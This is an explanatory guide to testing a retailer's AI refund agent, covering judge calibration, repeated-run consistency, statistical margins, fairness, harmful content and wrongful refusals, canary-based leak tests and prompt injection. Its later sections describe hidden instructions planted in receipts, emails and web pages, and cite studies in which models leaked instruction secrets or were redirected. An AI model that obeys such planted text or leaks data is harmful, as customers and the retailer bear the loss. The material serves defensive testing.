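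The judge agrees with the clerks on 365 of the 400 conversations, or 91%. A judge that passed every conversation would agree on 75% and be useless. To calculate kappa, the retailer first works out how often the clerks and the judge would agree by chance:

Chance agreement = (300/400 × 305/400) + (100/400 × 95/400) = 63%

Kappa = (0.9125 − 0.63125) / (1 − 0.63125) = about 0.76

The table also gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of acceptable conversations that it passes (285/300, or 95%), and its specificity, which is the share of faulty ones that it flags (80/100, or 80%). Kappa depends on the share of conversations that are faulty as well as on the judge. If only 5% were faulty and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, agreement would rise to 94% but kappa would fall to 0.55.

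The judge then scores a large batch of new conversations and passes 88%. This isn't the true share of acceptable conversations, because the judge wrongly flags some good ones and passes some bad ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that researchers have long used for imperfect medical tests:

True rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

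= (0.88 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.68 / 0.75 = about 90.7%

In 1,000 new conversations, about 907 would be acceptable and 93 faulty. The judge would pass about 861 of the acceptable ones and 19 of the faulty ones, 880 in all. Of the 120 it would flag, about 45 would be false alarms. With this judge, the uncorrected score understates true rates above 80% and overstates those below 80%, so it makes a poor agent look better than it is.

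The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The clerks' final labels are right.
- The judge does better than chance, so sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.
- The calibration conversations are a separate sample from the new ones, and the team didn't use them to improve the judge's instructions.
- The judge is as good at recognising acceptable and faulty conversations in the new batch as it was in the calibration set.

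The proportion of faulty conversations doesn't have to stay the same. Faults are rare, so the retailer can collect extra ones from failed tests and complaints. These should be typical faults, because if the team picks only obvious ones, the judge will seem better at finding faults than it is.

The last assumption can fail when the agent changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested two judges on two models' answers to exam questions. On the biology questions, both judges distinguished right from wrong answers much better for one model than for the other. Applying one model's calibration to both could make the worse model appear better.

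The same could happen to the retailer. Suppose the old agent handles 88% of conversations acceptably and the new one 85%, but the new agent's mistakes are more convincing and the judge catches only 60%. Correcting the scores with the old calibration would give 88% for the old agent and 89% for the new one.

Even if every assumption holds, the 90.7% is uncertain because the retailer estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity from only 400 conversations. A different 400 would give slightly different figures. Lee and colleagues' method gives a plausible range of about 88% to 94% for the true rate, however many new conversations the judge scores. Labelling more conversations would narrow this range, and a weaker judge would widen it.

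This judge's margin of error is about three percentage points, so it can't show whether the agent meets the 1% limit on wrong refund decisions. To check that limit, the retailer needs rules that compare decisions with known right answers, and clerks to review the cases that rules can't settle. The judge is better suited to questions such as whether replies explain refusals clearly.

### Whether AI judges can replace human review

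The strongest reason to replace human reviewers is scale. A clerk who spent two minutes reading each of the retailer's 40,000 monthly conversations would need more than 1,300 hours a month. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid for 2026 language models, judging 40,000 short answers like those in their tests would cost between about $12 and $290. Judging whole conversations would cost more. The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. These cost far less than the language models, but all eight were sensitive to position and tone.

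Newer judges can also agree closely with people. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, an AI judge and human reviewers agreed in 97 of 100 sampled runs on whether the agent had succeeded, with a kappa of 0.94. But only one person labelled each run, so the result doesn't show how often two people would have agreed. Success on a phone task may also be easier to recognise than a fair refusal.

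The reason to keep people is that an AI judge's accuracy can't be measured without them. In the invented example, the judge misses one faulty conversation in five. Clerks who read only the conversations it flags will never see the ones it misses, so they also need to read a random sample of those it passes. About 2% of these would be faulty, so a clerk who read 200 would find about four.

If the clerks labelled 400 randomly chosen new conversations themselves, their estimate of the overall rate would be slightly more precise than the judge's corrected one. The judge is worth using when the retailer can reuse the same calibration for many batches, or wants to find individual faults among thousands of conversations.

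IMDA wants AI judges to supplement expert judgement rather than replace it, especially when the stakes are high. This still seems right even though models have improved, but people don't have to read everything. The retailer can use the AI judge for most of the routine scoring of clarity and politeness. Clerks should keep labelling samples and review every suspected data disclosure or missed safety report.

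The retailer must recalibrate the judge whenever it changes the judge's model or instructions, the agent's model, or the refund policy. New products, new languages and different kinds of customers are also good reasons to recalibrate. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a judge's loss of agreement with the intended human standard, which can happen when the cases change even if the judge doesn't.

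A supplier may also update the judge's model without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly having the judge score some old conversations that have fixed human labels. If its verdicts on these change, the judge has changed. If the verdicts stay the same while scores on new conversations fall, the cause is more likely the agent or the customers' requests.

Old conversations can't show how the judge handles new situations, so the retailer also needs fresh labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company system in which people label about 300 items a week, with extra attention to new products. If the judge's agreement with these labels falls, the team revises the judge's scoring instructions, and a person reviews the changes before the judge uses them. The team keeps the previous version in case the new one is worse.

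## Repeated runs, reliability and statistical uncertainty

Even with a perfect grader, the retailer would not know how far to trust a score. Suppose the retailer runs the $140 coffee machine case twice. In one run the refund agent correctly passes the claim to a clerk, but in the other it makes two $70 payments. The retailer needs to know how often each result would occur, and whether the agent would do as well on requests outside the test set.

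### Why the same task can succeed and fail

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. Yet NAAIMES warns that outputs still vary at zero.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why an agent can act differently when it repeats the same task. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the supplier's server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks. Every later step builds on that choice, so one run may begin by looking up the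 customer's purchase and another by promising a refund. A simulated customer may also word its replies differently in each run.

### Average success and consistency

Average success is the share of all runs in which the agent succeeds. Consistency is the extent to which it gets the same result every time on the same task. Two measures with confusingly similar names describe repeated runs:

- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
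- **pass^k** is the chance that all k runs succeed.

Researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for programming, where automatic tests can identify a working attempt. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, for work such as customer service, which has to go right every time.

To estimate pass^k for a task, the tester runs it n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

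pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, and it is zero if c is less than k. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Suppose the agent handles the coffee machine case correctly in 8 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten runs. Both runs succeed in 28 of these pairs, so pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. Both fail in only one pair, so pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%. The tester does this for every task and averages the results. The formulas are valid only if earlier runs don't affect later ones (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026), which the reset between runs should ensure.

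Suppose two hypothetical agents both succeed in 90% of their runs. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 0.9⁸, or about 43% | 90% |

With agent B, the retailer should find out what the failed tasks have in common. If they all involve discounted bundles, it can send those requests to a clerk until the developers fix the fault, and let the agent handle everything else. Agent A has no such group of difficult requests, so the retailer would need a control that applies to every request, such as a rule that compares each payment with the order, or a clerk's approval. Without one, it shouldn't let agent A pay refunds by itself.

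The two agents would still make the same number of mistakes, 1,000 in every 10,000 decisions, so pass^8 doesn't help estimate the monthly loss. Pass^8 matters because customers expect equal treatment. If eight customers return broken kettles of the same model, agent A has only a 43% chance of treating all of them correctly. An inconsistent agent is also easier to exploit. A customer with an invalid claim who tries agent A eight times has a 57% chance of getting at least one wrong payment.

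### Current results

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 simulated business tasks 20 times each. The tasks covered online retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal support, and a run passed only if it left exactly the right records. The results for four of the models show that the average pass rate is a poor guide to consistency.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in some runs | Tasks never passed |
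|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average score, but the number of tasks passed in every run was more than three times as high for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi-K3 passed 94% of the tasks at least once and 13% in every run. A supplier could truthfully advertise either figure, so a buyer should ask which measure a score is based on.

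The estimation method also affects the score. Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 31% for GPT-5.4, although the model passed only 25% of the tasks in all 20 runs. They raised each task's success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes counts as 0.36 rather than zero. They chose this method because it still distinguishes between models on hard tasks, but it overstates an agent's consistency.

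Some of the inconsistency may have come from the simulated customers. Two AI judges flagged unsupported or contradictory statements in 10% of the customers' follow-up messages to GPT-5.4 and 2% of those to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers checked a sample of such flags and confirmed only about half.

Retrying would help an agent like Kimi-K3 only if the software could detect that a run had failed. In a larger set of results from 12 models, 81% of the failed runs had changed a record and ended normally, so they would have looked like successes unless the records were checked.

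An agent can also be consistent at one kind of work and erratic at another. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent when the right decision was to go ahead than when it was to stop, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. The retailer should therefore calculate pass^k separately for claims the agent should pay and claims it should refuse.

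### The margin of error

Suppose an early version of the refund agent passes 270 of 300 test cases, each run once. Its score is 90%, but another 300 cases would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error measures this variation:

Standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 1.73 percentage points

95% confidence interval = 90% ± 1.96 × 1.73 = 86.6% to 93.4%

If the retailer repeated the whole test many times with new cases, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true success rate, provided the cases are independent and a fair sample of what customers ask for. Ali and colleagues propose comparing the pass mark with the less favourable end of the interval, which is 86.6% here, so this version would not meet a pass mark of 90%.

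More cases narrow the interval slowly. Halving it takes four times as many cases, and a margin of one percentage point takes about 3,460:

Cases needed = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01² = about 3,460

The simple formula fails when an agent makes no mistakes. For 300 passes in 300 cases, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the retailer could be certain that the agent never fails. A better method is to work out how likely a perfect score would be if the agent were only just bad enough to reject. The retailer's limit, which it derived from the losses it will accept, is an error rate of 1%. An agent with exactly that rate would get through n independent cases without an error with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at 299 cases:

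0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95%

The retailer therefore needs 299 independent cases without an error before it can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1%. If the agent makes one error, the retailer needs 473 cases in total, and if it makes two, 628.

Such a small test would reject many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without an error. With 2,000 cases, the retailer could allow 12 errors at the same confidence level, and this agent would pass about 79% of the time.

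### Why repeated runs are not new cases

The retailer would not meet the requirement by writing 38 cases and running each of them eight times, even though this gives 304 runs. Suppose the agent always fails in 5% of the situations customers bring to it and always succeeds in the rest. There is a 14% chance that 38 randomly chosen cases include none of the situations in which it fails, however often the retailer repeats them. The agent would then pass all 304 runs despite a true error rate five times the limit.

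Repeated runs can still make an average more precise, depending on how the agent fails. The correct method is to average the runs of each task first and then measure how much those task averages vary:

Standard error = standard deviation of the task averages / √number of tasks

With 300 tasks run eight times each, agent A's score would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, because the repeated runs average out most of the random variation in its results. Agent B's margin would stay at 3.4 points, the same as with one run, because it gets the same result every time it repeats a task.

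A team that treated all 2,400 runs as independent would report a margin of 1.2 points for both agents. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, the correct standard error can be more than three times the one people usually report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

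### A fixed test and the wider set of tasks

Agent B would score 90% again tomorrow on the same 300 cases, so its score is uncertain only if the retailer wants to know how it would do on new cases. It might score 87% or 93% on 300 of those.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in that set. The retailer needs benchmark accuracy when it reruns a fixed set of regression tests to see whether an update has broken anything. It needs generalized accuracy for a release decision, because new customers will bring new cases.

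NIST researchers compared methods of estimating benchmark accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy across similar questions. They used simulated data and results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The usual formula for the standard error divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. It gave valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much too wide because it includes uncertainty about the choice of questions even though that choice is fixed. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that one is better on similar questions.

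The researchers also tried generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

Here p is the chance of a correct answer. The method estimates ability and difficulty together from all the results, usually assuming that the difficulties follow a bell curve. It gave scores similar to the simple average, with narrower intervals, but its estimates are trustworthy only if assumptions like this one hold.

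The method also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Results on word problems about tables varied more between questions but less between runs than results on questions about logical fallacies. The table results resembled agent B's, and the fallacy results resembled agent A's.

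On a set of science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models. The refunds that are hard for the retailer's clerks may therefore not be the ones that are hard for the agent. The study used questions with set answers, so it offers no direct evidence about agents that hold conversations and change records.

Statistical methods alone cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of test cases. Suppose half of the retailer's test cases are difficult, compared with 10% of real requests, and the agent gets 99% of simple cases and 81% of difficult ones right. Its test score is 90%, but its expected success rate in use is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 81%, or 97.2%. The retailer should report the success rate for each group separately and weight the rates by each group's share of real requests.

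### The Princeton study of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University borrowed their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide it into four dimensions with 12 measures.

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost? | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Five rewordings of each task, changed data formats, and faults injected with a probability of 20% |
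| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to be wrong? | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how serious are the violations? | An AI judge reads the traces |

They measure consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging this over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A would score about 0.64 and agent B 1. Because predictable failure raises the score as much as predictable success, a company has to read it alongside average success.

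The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 general research tasks and the 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench that had no known errors.

Over those two years the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They usually chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but took them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models find more ways to attempt a task.

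Newer models were better at matching their stated confidence to their average success rate, but not always better at telling which of their answers were wrong. If an agent reports 90% confidence in every refund and gets 90% right, it is perfectly calibrated, but the retailer can't use its confidence to choose which refunds to hand to a clerk for checking. Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

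The researchers report safety separately from their overall reliability score. They also argue that an agent's independence should determine how reliable it has to be. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

The study has important limits. It used one harness for each set of tasks, and an AI judge assessed safety. It had only 26 airline tasks, so a 90% success rate on them would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and small differences between models could be due to chance. Setting the temperature to zero where possible may also have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

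More recent results suggest that some models have improved. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on 75% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 did so on 68%, compared with 34% for the older GPT-5.4. But the figure for Kimi-K3, also released in 2026, was only 20%, so a company can't assume that a new model will be consistent.

### Comparing two versions

When the retailer changes its agent, it should test the old and new versions on the same cases. Suppose the old version passes 270 of 300 and the new one passes 279.

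| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 267 | 3 |
| **Old version fails** | 12 | 18 |

The two versions got the same result on 285 cases, so those cases don't show which is better. Of the 15 cases that changed, 12 improved and three got worse. If the versions were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Ali and colleagues recommend for paired comparisons. If the retailer ignored the pairing and compared only the totals, the improvement would look unconvincing, because chance alone would produce a difference this large about 19% of the time.

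Someone should also read the three cases that got worse. If the new version discloses another customer's address in any of them, it fails regardless of its total. If the retailer runs each case several times, it can instead compare the two versions' average on each case.

*A Calibrated Instrument* describes two precautions. One is to compare a version with itself first. Any clear difference between two batches of runs from the same version points to a fault in the test, such as an environment that doesn't reset properly. The other is to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. If the retailer wants to switch to a cheaper model, it must set the largest drop it would accept, such as half a percentage point, and run enough cases to rule out a bigger one. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small test will miss most differences.

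### Testing until something passes

Rerunning one version until it passes is as misleading as trying many versions on the held-back cases. Suppose the retailer requires at least 270 clear explanations in 300 refusals, and a version has an 88% chance of explaining each refusal clearly. This version should fail, but it has about a 16% chance of passing by luck. If the team reruns the test up to five times and stops at the first pass, its chance of passing rises to about 59%.

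Checking many measures causes a similar problem. Comparing two equally good versions on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Ali and colleagues use Holm's correction to limit this risk. For each measure, they calculate the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. With 20 measures, the smallest probability must be below 5%/20, the next below 5%/19, and so on. They stop at the first probability that misses its threshold, and only the differences that passed before it count as statistically significant.

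The best protection is to write down the number of cases, the number of runs and the pass mark before testing, and then to count every run. NAAIMES describes such a plan, known as preregistration, as best practice. The plan should say how many cases the team will add if the result is too close to call, and the team must combine the new results with the original ones. Testing more cases still gives a poor version another chance to pass, so the plan should set a higher standard of evidence than for a single test.

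### The cost of repeated runs

If one run costs $0.20, an assumed figure, running 300 tasks eight times costs:

300 × 8 × $0.20 = $480

Comparing two versions this way costs $960. The retailer should measure its own cost per run in a small trial, because models differ widely in how much text they process. In Li and colleagues' retail tasks, Claude Opus 5 processed about 287,000 tokens per run and GPT-5.4 about 115,000.

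For the same $480, the retailer could run 2,400 different cases once each, which would give a more precise estimate of average success but no information about consistency. It would also have to prepare 2,100 more cases. If a clerk needs 15 minutes to write and check each one, that is 525 hours of work, which would cost far more than the runs.

A sensible plan is to run the 300 tasks once after each significant change, which costs $60, and eight times when a version is a candidate for release. Testing the 1% limit on wrong refund decisions requires a separate test with more cases. The retailer could take 2,000 past requests, have clerks check the old decisions at about three minutes each, and run every request once. The checking would take 100 hours of the clerks' time, and the runs would cost $400.

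## Testing for unfairness, harmful content, data leaks and manipulation

The refund agent could meet its 1% limit on wrong decisions even if most of those errors affected customers with foreign-sounding names. A sample of past requests would also contain few attempts to get other people's data, and perhaps no attempts to trick an AI agent into paying. The retailer therefore needs to test for these failures directly. IMDA's Starter Kit describes such tests for text, and the retailer has to extend them to its agent's tool calls and the records it changes.

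### Unfair decisions

A parity test compares results across groups, such as the share of valid claims the agent refuses from men and from women. To run one, the retailer needs to know each customer's group and the right decision in each case. A perturbation test changes one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name, and checks whether the result changes. The retailer can start with perturbation tests because they don't require either piece of information.

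In this invented example, testers write 500 refund requests and submit each one twice, changing only the customer's name from one common in an ethnic minority to one common in the majority.

| | Approved under second name | Refused under second name |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved under first name** | 382 | 6 |
| **Refused under first name** | 18 | 94 |

The decision changed in 24 pairs, a "decision-flip rate" of 4.8%. This rate alone is poor evidence of bias because the agent sometimes decides identical requests differently. The direction of the changes is more telling, since 18 pairs went against the first name and only six against the second. McNemar's test, which the retailer also uses to compare two versions of its agent, measures this imbalance:

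Statistic = (18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 144 / 24 = 6.0

If the name made no difference, a result at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.014). The exact calculation gives 2.3% and is safer with so few changed pairs. Using the first name led to 12 more refusals in 500 requests, a difference of 2.4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 1.9 points.

This is reasonable evidence of bias against one name, but not yet against a group. The agent may be reacting to something else about the name, such as the age it suggests, so testers should use many names for each group. IMDA also recommends changing indirect clues, such as a mention of pregnancy, and combinations of details. If the retailer makes several comparisons at once, it again needs Holm's correction.

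An agent can also treat two customers differently even when it gives both a refund. It might ask only one of them for a photo of the broken kettle, or pass one case to a clerk and make that customer wait. Testers should compare the refund amounts, the tool calls and the number of questions asked, as well as the decisions.

The size of a difference matters too. Asenion, the firm that tested MIND Interview's screening software, gave imaginary candidates identical answers and varied only their sex and race. It applied the US "four-fifths rule", under which a group's success rate may indicate bias if it is below 80% of the reference group's. The refund agent would easily pass, because it approved 388 requests under the first name and 400 under the second, a ratio of 97%. A retailer that relied only on this rule would detect larger gaps but miss this one.

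### Conflicting definitions of fairness

Suppose a parity test covers two groups that differ in how many of their claims are valid. The error rates in this example are invented, and they are set far above the retailer's limit so that the arithmetic is easier to follow.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Valid claims | 900 | 600 |
| Valid claims approved (95%) | 855 | 570 |
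| Invalid claims approved (10%) | 10 | 40 |
| Share of all claims approved | 86.5% | 61.0% |
| Share of approved claims that were valid | 98.8% | 93.4% |

The agent is fair by the "equalised odds" definition, because valid claims have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do invalid claims. It is still suspect under the four-fifths rule, because group B's approval rate is only 71% of group A's. To equalise the approval rates, the retailer would have to refuse more valid claims from group A or pay more invalid ones from group B. Even an agent that made no errors would approve 90% of group A's claims and 60% of group B's. IMDA accepts that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and wants companies to choose a definition based on which errors matter most.

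For refunds, the best fairness measure to start with is whether valid claims have an equal chance of approval across customer groups, because a wrong refusal harms the customer. IMDA warns that this measure ignores invalid claims and is safer when a person reviews the decisions. Nobody reviews the agent's small refunds in advance, so the retailer should also compare how often the agent pays invalid claims from each group.

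It should then find out why so few of group B's claims are valid. If the policy requires a kind of receipt that these customers rarely have, that rule may be unfair, and a test that uses the policy to define the correct decision can't detect this.

### Data for fairness tests

The retailer doesn't record its customers' ethnicity, and data-protection law restricts whether it can start. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened the exception that allows the use of such data to detect bias, which previously covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. Lawmakers recognised that deployers and other AI systems can cause bias too. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

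Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, providers and deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct biases that could cause serious harm or unlawful discrimination. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- They limit reuse of the data and protect it with strong security, including pseudonyms.
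- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- They delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- They record why they needed it and why other data was not enough.

The article does not require such tests. Its first condition gives the retailer a legal reason to try paired requests from imaginary customers before collecting any data, and its fourth condition may make it hard to hire an outside testing firm.

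The UK government's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* warns that guesses about ethnicity based on names or postcodes can be damagingly inaccurate and will probably still count as personal or sensitive data. It suggests that methods that estimate patterns for whole areas or groups, without labelling individuals, are more promising.

### Harmful content and wrongful refusals

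IMDA's guidance covers illegal content, content that breaks the company's own policy, and socially harmful content such as hate speech or dangerous advice. The refund agent is more likely to give dangerous advice than to produce hate speech. For example, it might tell a customer how to repair a scorched heater at home.

Testers need to measure severity (how much harm a reply could do), frequency (the share of conversations that contain harmful replies) and ease of elicitation (how little it takes to get one, for example the number of messages). An insult in reply to an ordinary refund request is more worrying than the same insult after 20 hostile messages, because thousands of customers send ordinary requests. The test messages should therefore range from harmless to ambiguous to openly malicious. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test messages for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad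 one.

Public test sets can supply some of these messages, but they may miss local slang and laws. They also have little to do with refunds, so an agent that politely declines to discuss anything else could score well without being tested on how it treats its own customers.

An agent can take a dangerous action while giving a harmless reply. If a customer reports that a heater caught fire and the agent sends a polite reply and another heater of the same model, a filter that checks only the text will find nothing wrong. The test case has to require an urgent safety report and forbid the replacement.

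As with refund decisions, testers must also count wrongful refusals. Some legitimate messages sound alarming, such as a complaint that a pressure cooker exploded and burned someone's hand. XSTest, a public test set, has 250 safe requests that resemble dangerous ones and 200 that a model should refuse. The retailer would write its own test set, since its agent may rightly decline many of XSTest's safe requests as off-topic. These invented results show what could happen if the retailer made its filter stricter.

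| Test messages | Failure | Old filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 requests for harmful content | Harmful reply | 12 (6%) | 2 (1%) |
| 200 legitimate complaints that sound alarming | Wrongful refusal | 4 (2%) | 36 (18%) |

If 400 of the retailer's 40,000 monthly conversations contain such complaints, the stricter filter would turn away 72 customers a month instead of eight, and some of them would be reporting dangerous products.

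To fix the filter, IMDA recommends running the misclassified messages through it separately and examining their scores. If a harmful message scored just below the blocking threshold, lowering the threshold for that type of content may be enough. If the score was low, the filter failed to detect the harmful content and the retailer needs another filter alongside it.

### Data leaks

Testers can check for leaks by putting a unique made-up phrase, or "canary", in a fictional customer's order, then posing as someone else and trying to get the agent to reveal it. A simple rule can search for the phrase, which has no legitimate reason to appear. IMDA describes using this method to check an application's answers, but an agent can leak data without telling the customer anything, so the retailer should search the whole trace.

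| Where the phrase appears | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The result of a tool call | The order system returned a record this customer may not see |
| An email or note the agent wrote | The agent copied private data into another system |
| The reply | The agent disclosed the data to the customer |
| A later conversation | The agent's memory carried data from one customer to another |

IMDA also distinguishes the disclosure rate from the compliance rate, which counts attempts to help even if they fail. If the agent agrees to provide a neighbour's address but invents one, no data has leaked. The agent still complied, though, and might disclose the real address if the retailer later gave it a better search tool.

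Testers need an AI judge or a person to catch leaked data that has been translated or paraphrased, or that appears only in part, such as a partial phone number. They should also test every language the agent supports. When the testing firm Vulcan examined a manufacturer's internal chatbot, it found that guardrails that worked in English could fail in Chinese. Separate tests should check that customers can still get their own order details.

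Telling a model to keep a secret is weak protection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from an AI attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its default safety settings, gave away all the secrets in their instructions. When ordinary program code checked each reply before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

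The retailer could use a similar check to block any reply containing an address that doesn't belong to the current customer. It would need the same check on emails and notes. The agent's instructions should never contain passwords.

### Hidden instructions

A language model receives the company's instructions, the customer's message and any documents as text, and it can't reliably distinguish the parts it should obey from the rest. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent can therefore try to give it orders, which is called prompt injection. An attacker can do this directly, by writing to the agent, or indirectly, by hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or an attached receipt. The person who passes on the document may not know it contains hidden instructions.

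Limited permissions matter because the payment system can reject a refund to an unknown card even when the model has followed a hidden instruction. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 leaders and experts ranked permission frameworks for agents third among the most important work in AI security.

To test for indirect attacks, the team lists every outside source the agent reads and plants an instruction in a copy of each. The instruction should call for something harmless but easy to detect. Testers then send ordinary refund requests that make the agent read the altered copies, and check its tool calls as well as its replies. They should keep separate records of attempts that the payment system blocked and attempts that succeeded, because a blocked attempt shows a weakness in the model and a successful one shows a loss.

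Attack success alone is a misleading score, as these invented results show.

| Version of the agent | Attacks that succeed | Requests handled correctly under attack | Requests handled correctly without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 12% | 85% | 99% |
| Rejects any suspicious attachment | 1% | 40% | 79% |
| Removes suspicious text and continues | 3% | 91% | 98% |

The second version has the lowest attack success rate but fails a fifth of honest customers. The third is the better choice if permissions limit the damage from attacks that still succeed. The comparison has to include the version with no added defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed set of attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so any defence added to that model would have looked excellent.

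*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition to redirect agents with hidden instructions. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, in which the agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and some succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general approaches worked in 21 of the scenarios and on several families of models, so switching suppliers may not remove a weakness.

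These are rates per attempt, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the rates depend on the participants' skill and persistence. Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but 66% at the largest query budget.

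### The OWASP list for agents

Prompt injection is only one way to attack an agent. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, compiled a list of the ten most critical risks with help from more than 100 contributors. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list and named a real incident for six of the risks. The third column applies each risk to the retailer.

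| Code | Risk | What the retailer could test |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Whether text in a receipt changes what the agent does |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | Whether it splits a $140 refund into two payments |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Whether it can open orders this customer may not see |
| ASI04 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Whether it notices that a supplier has altered a tool |
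| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Whether a message can make it run a program |
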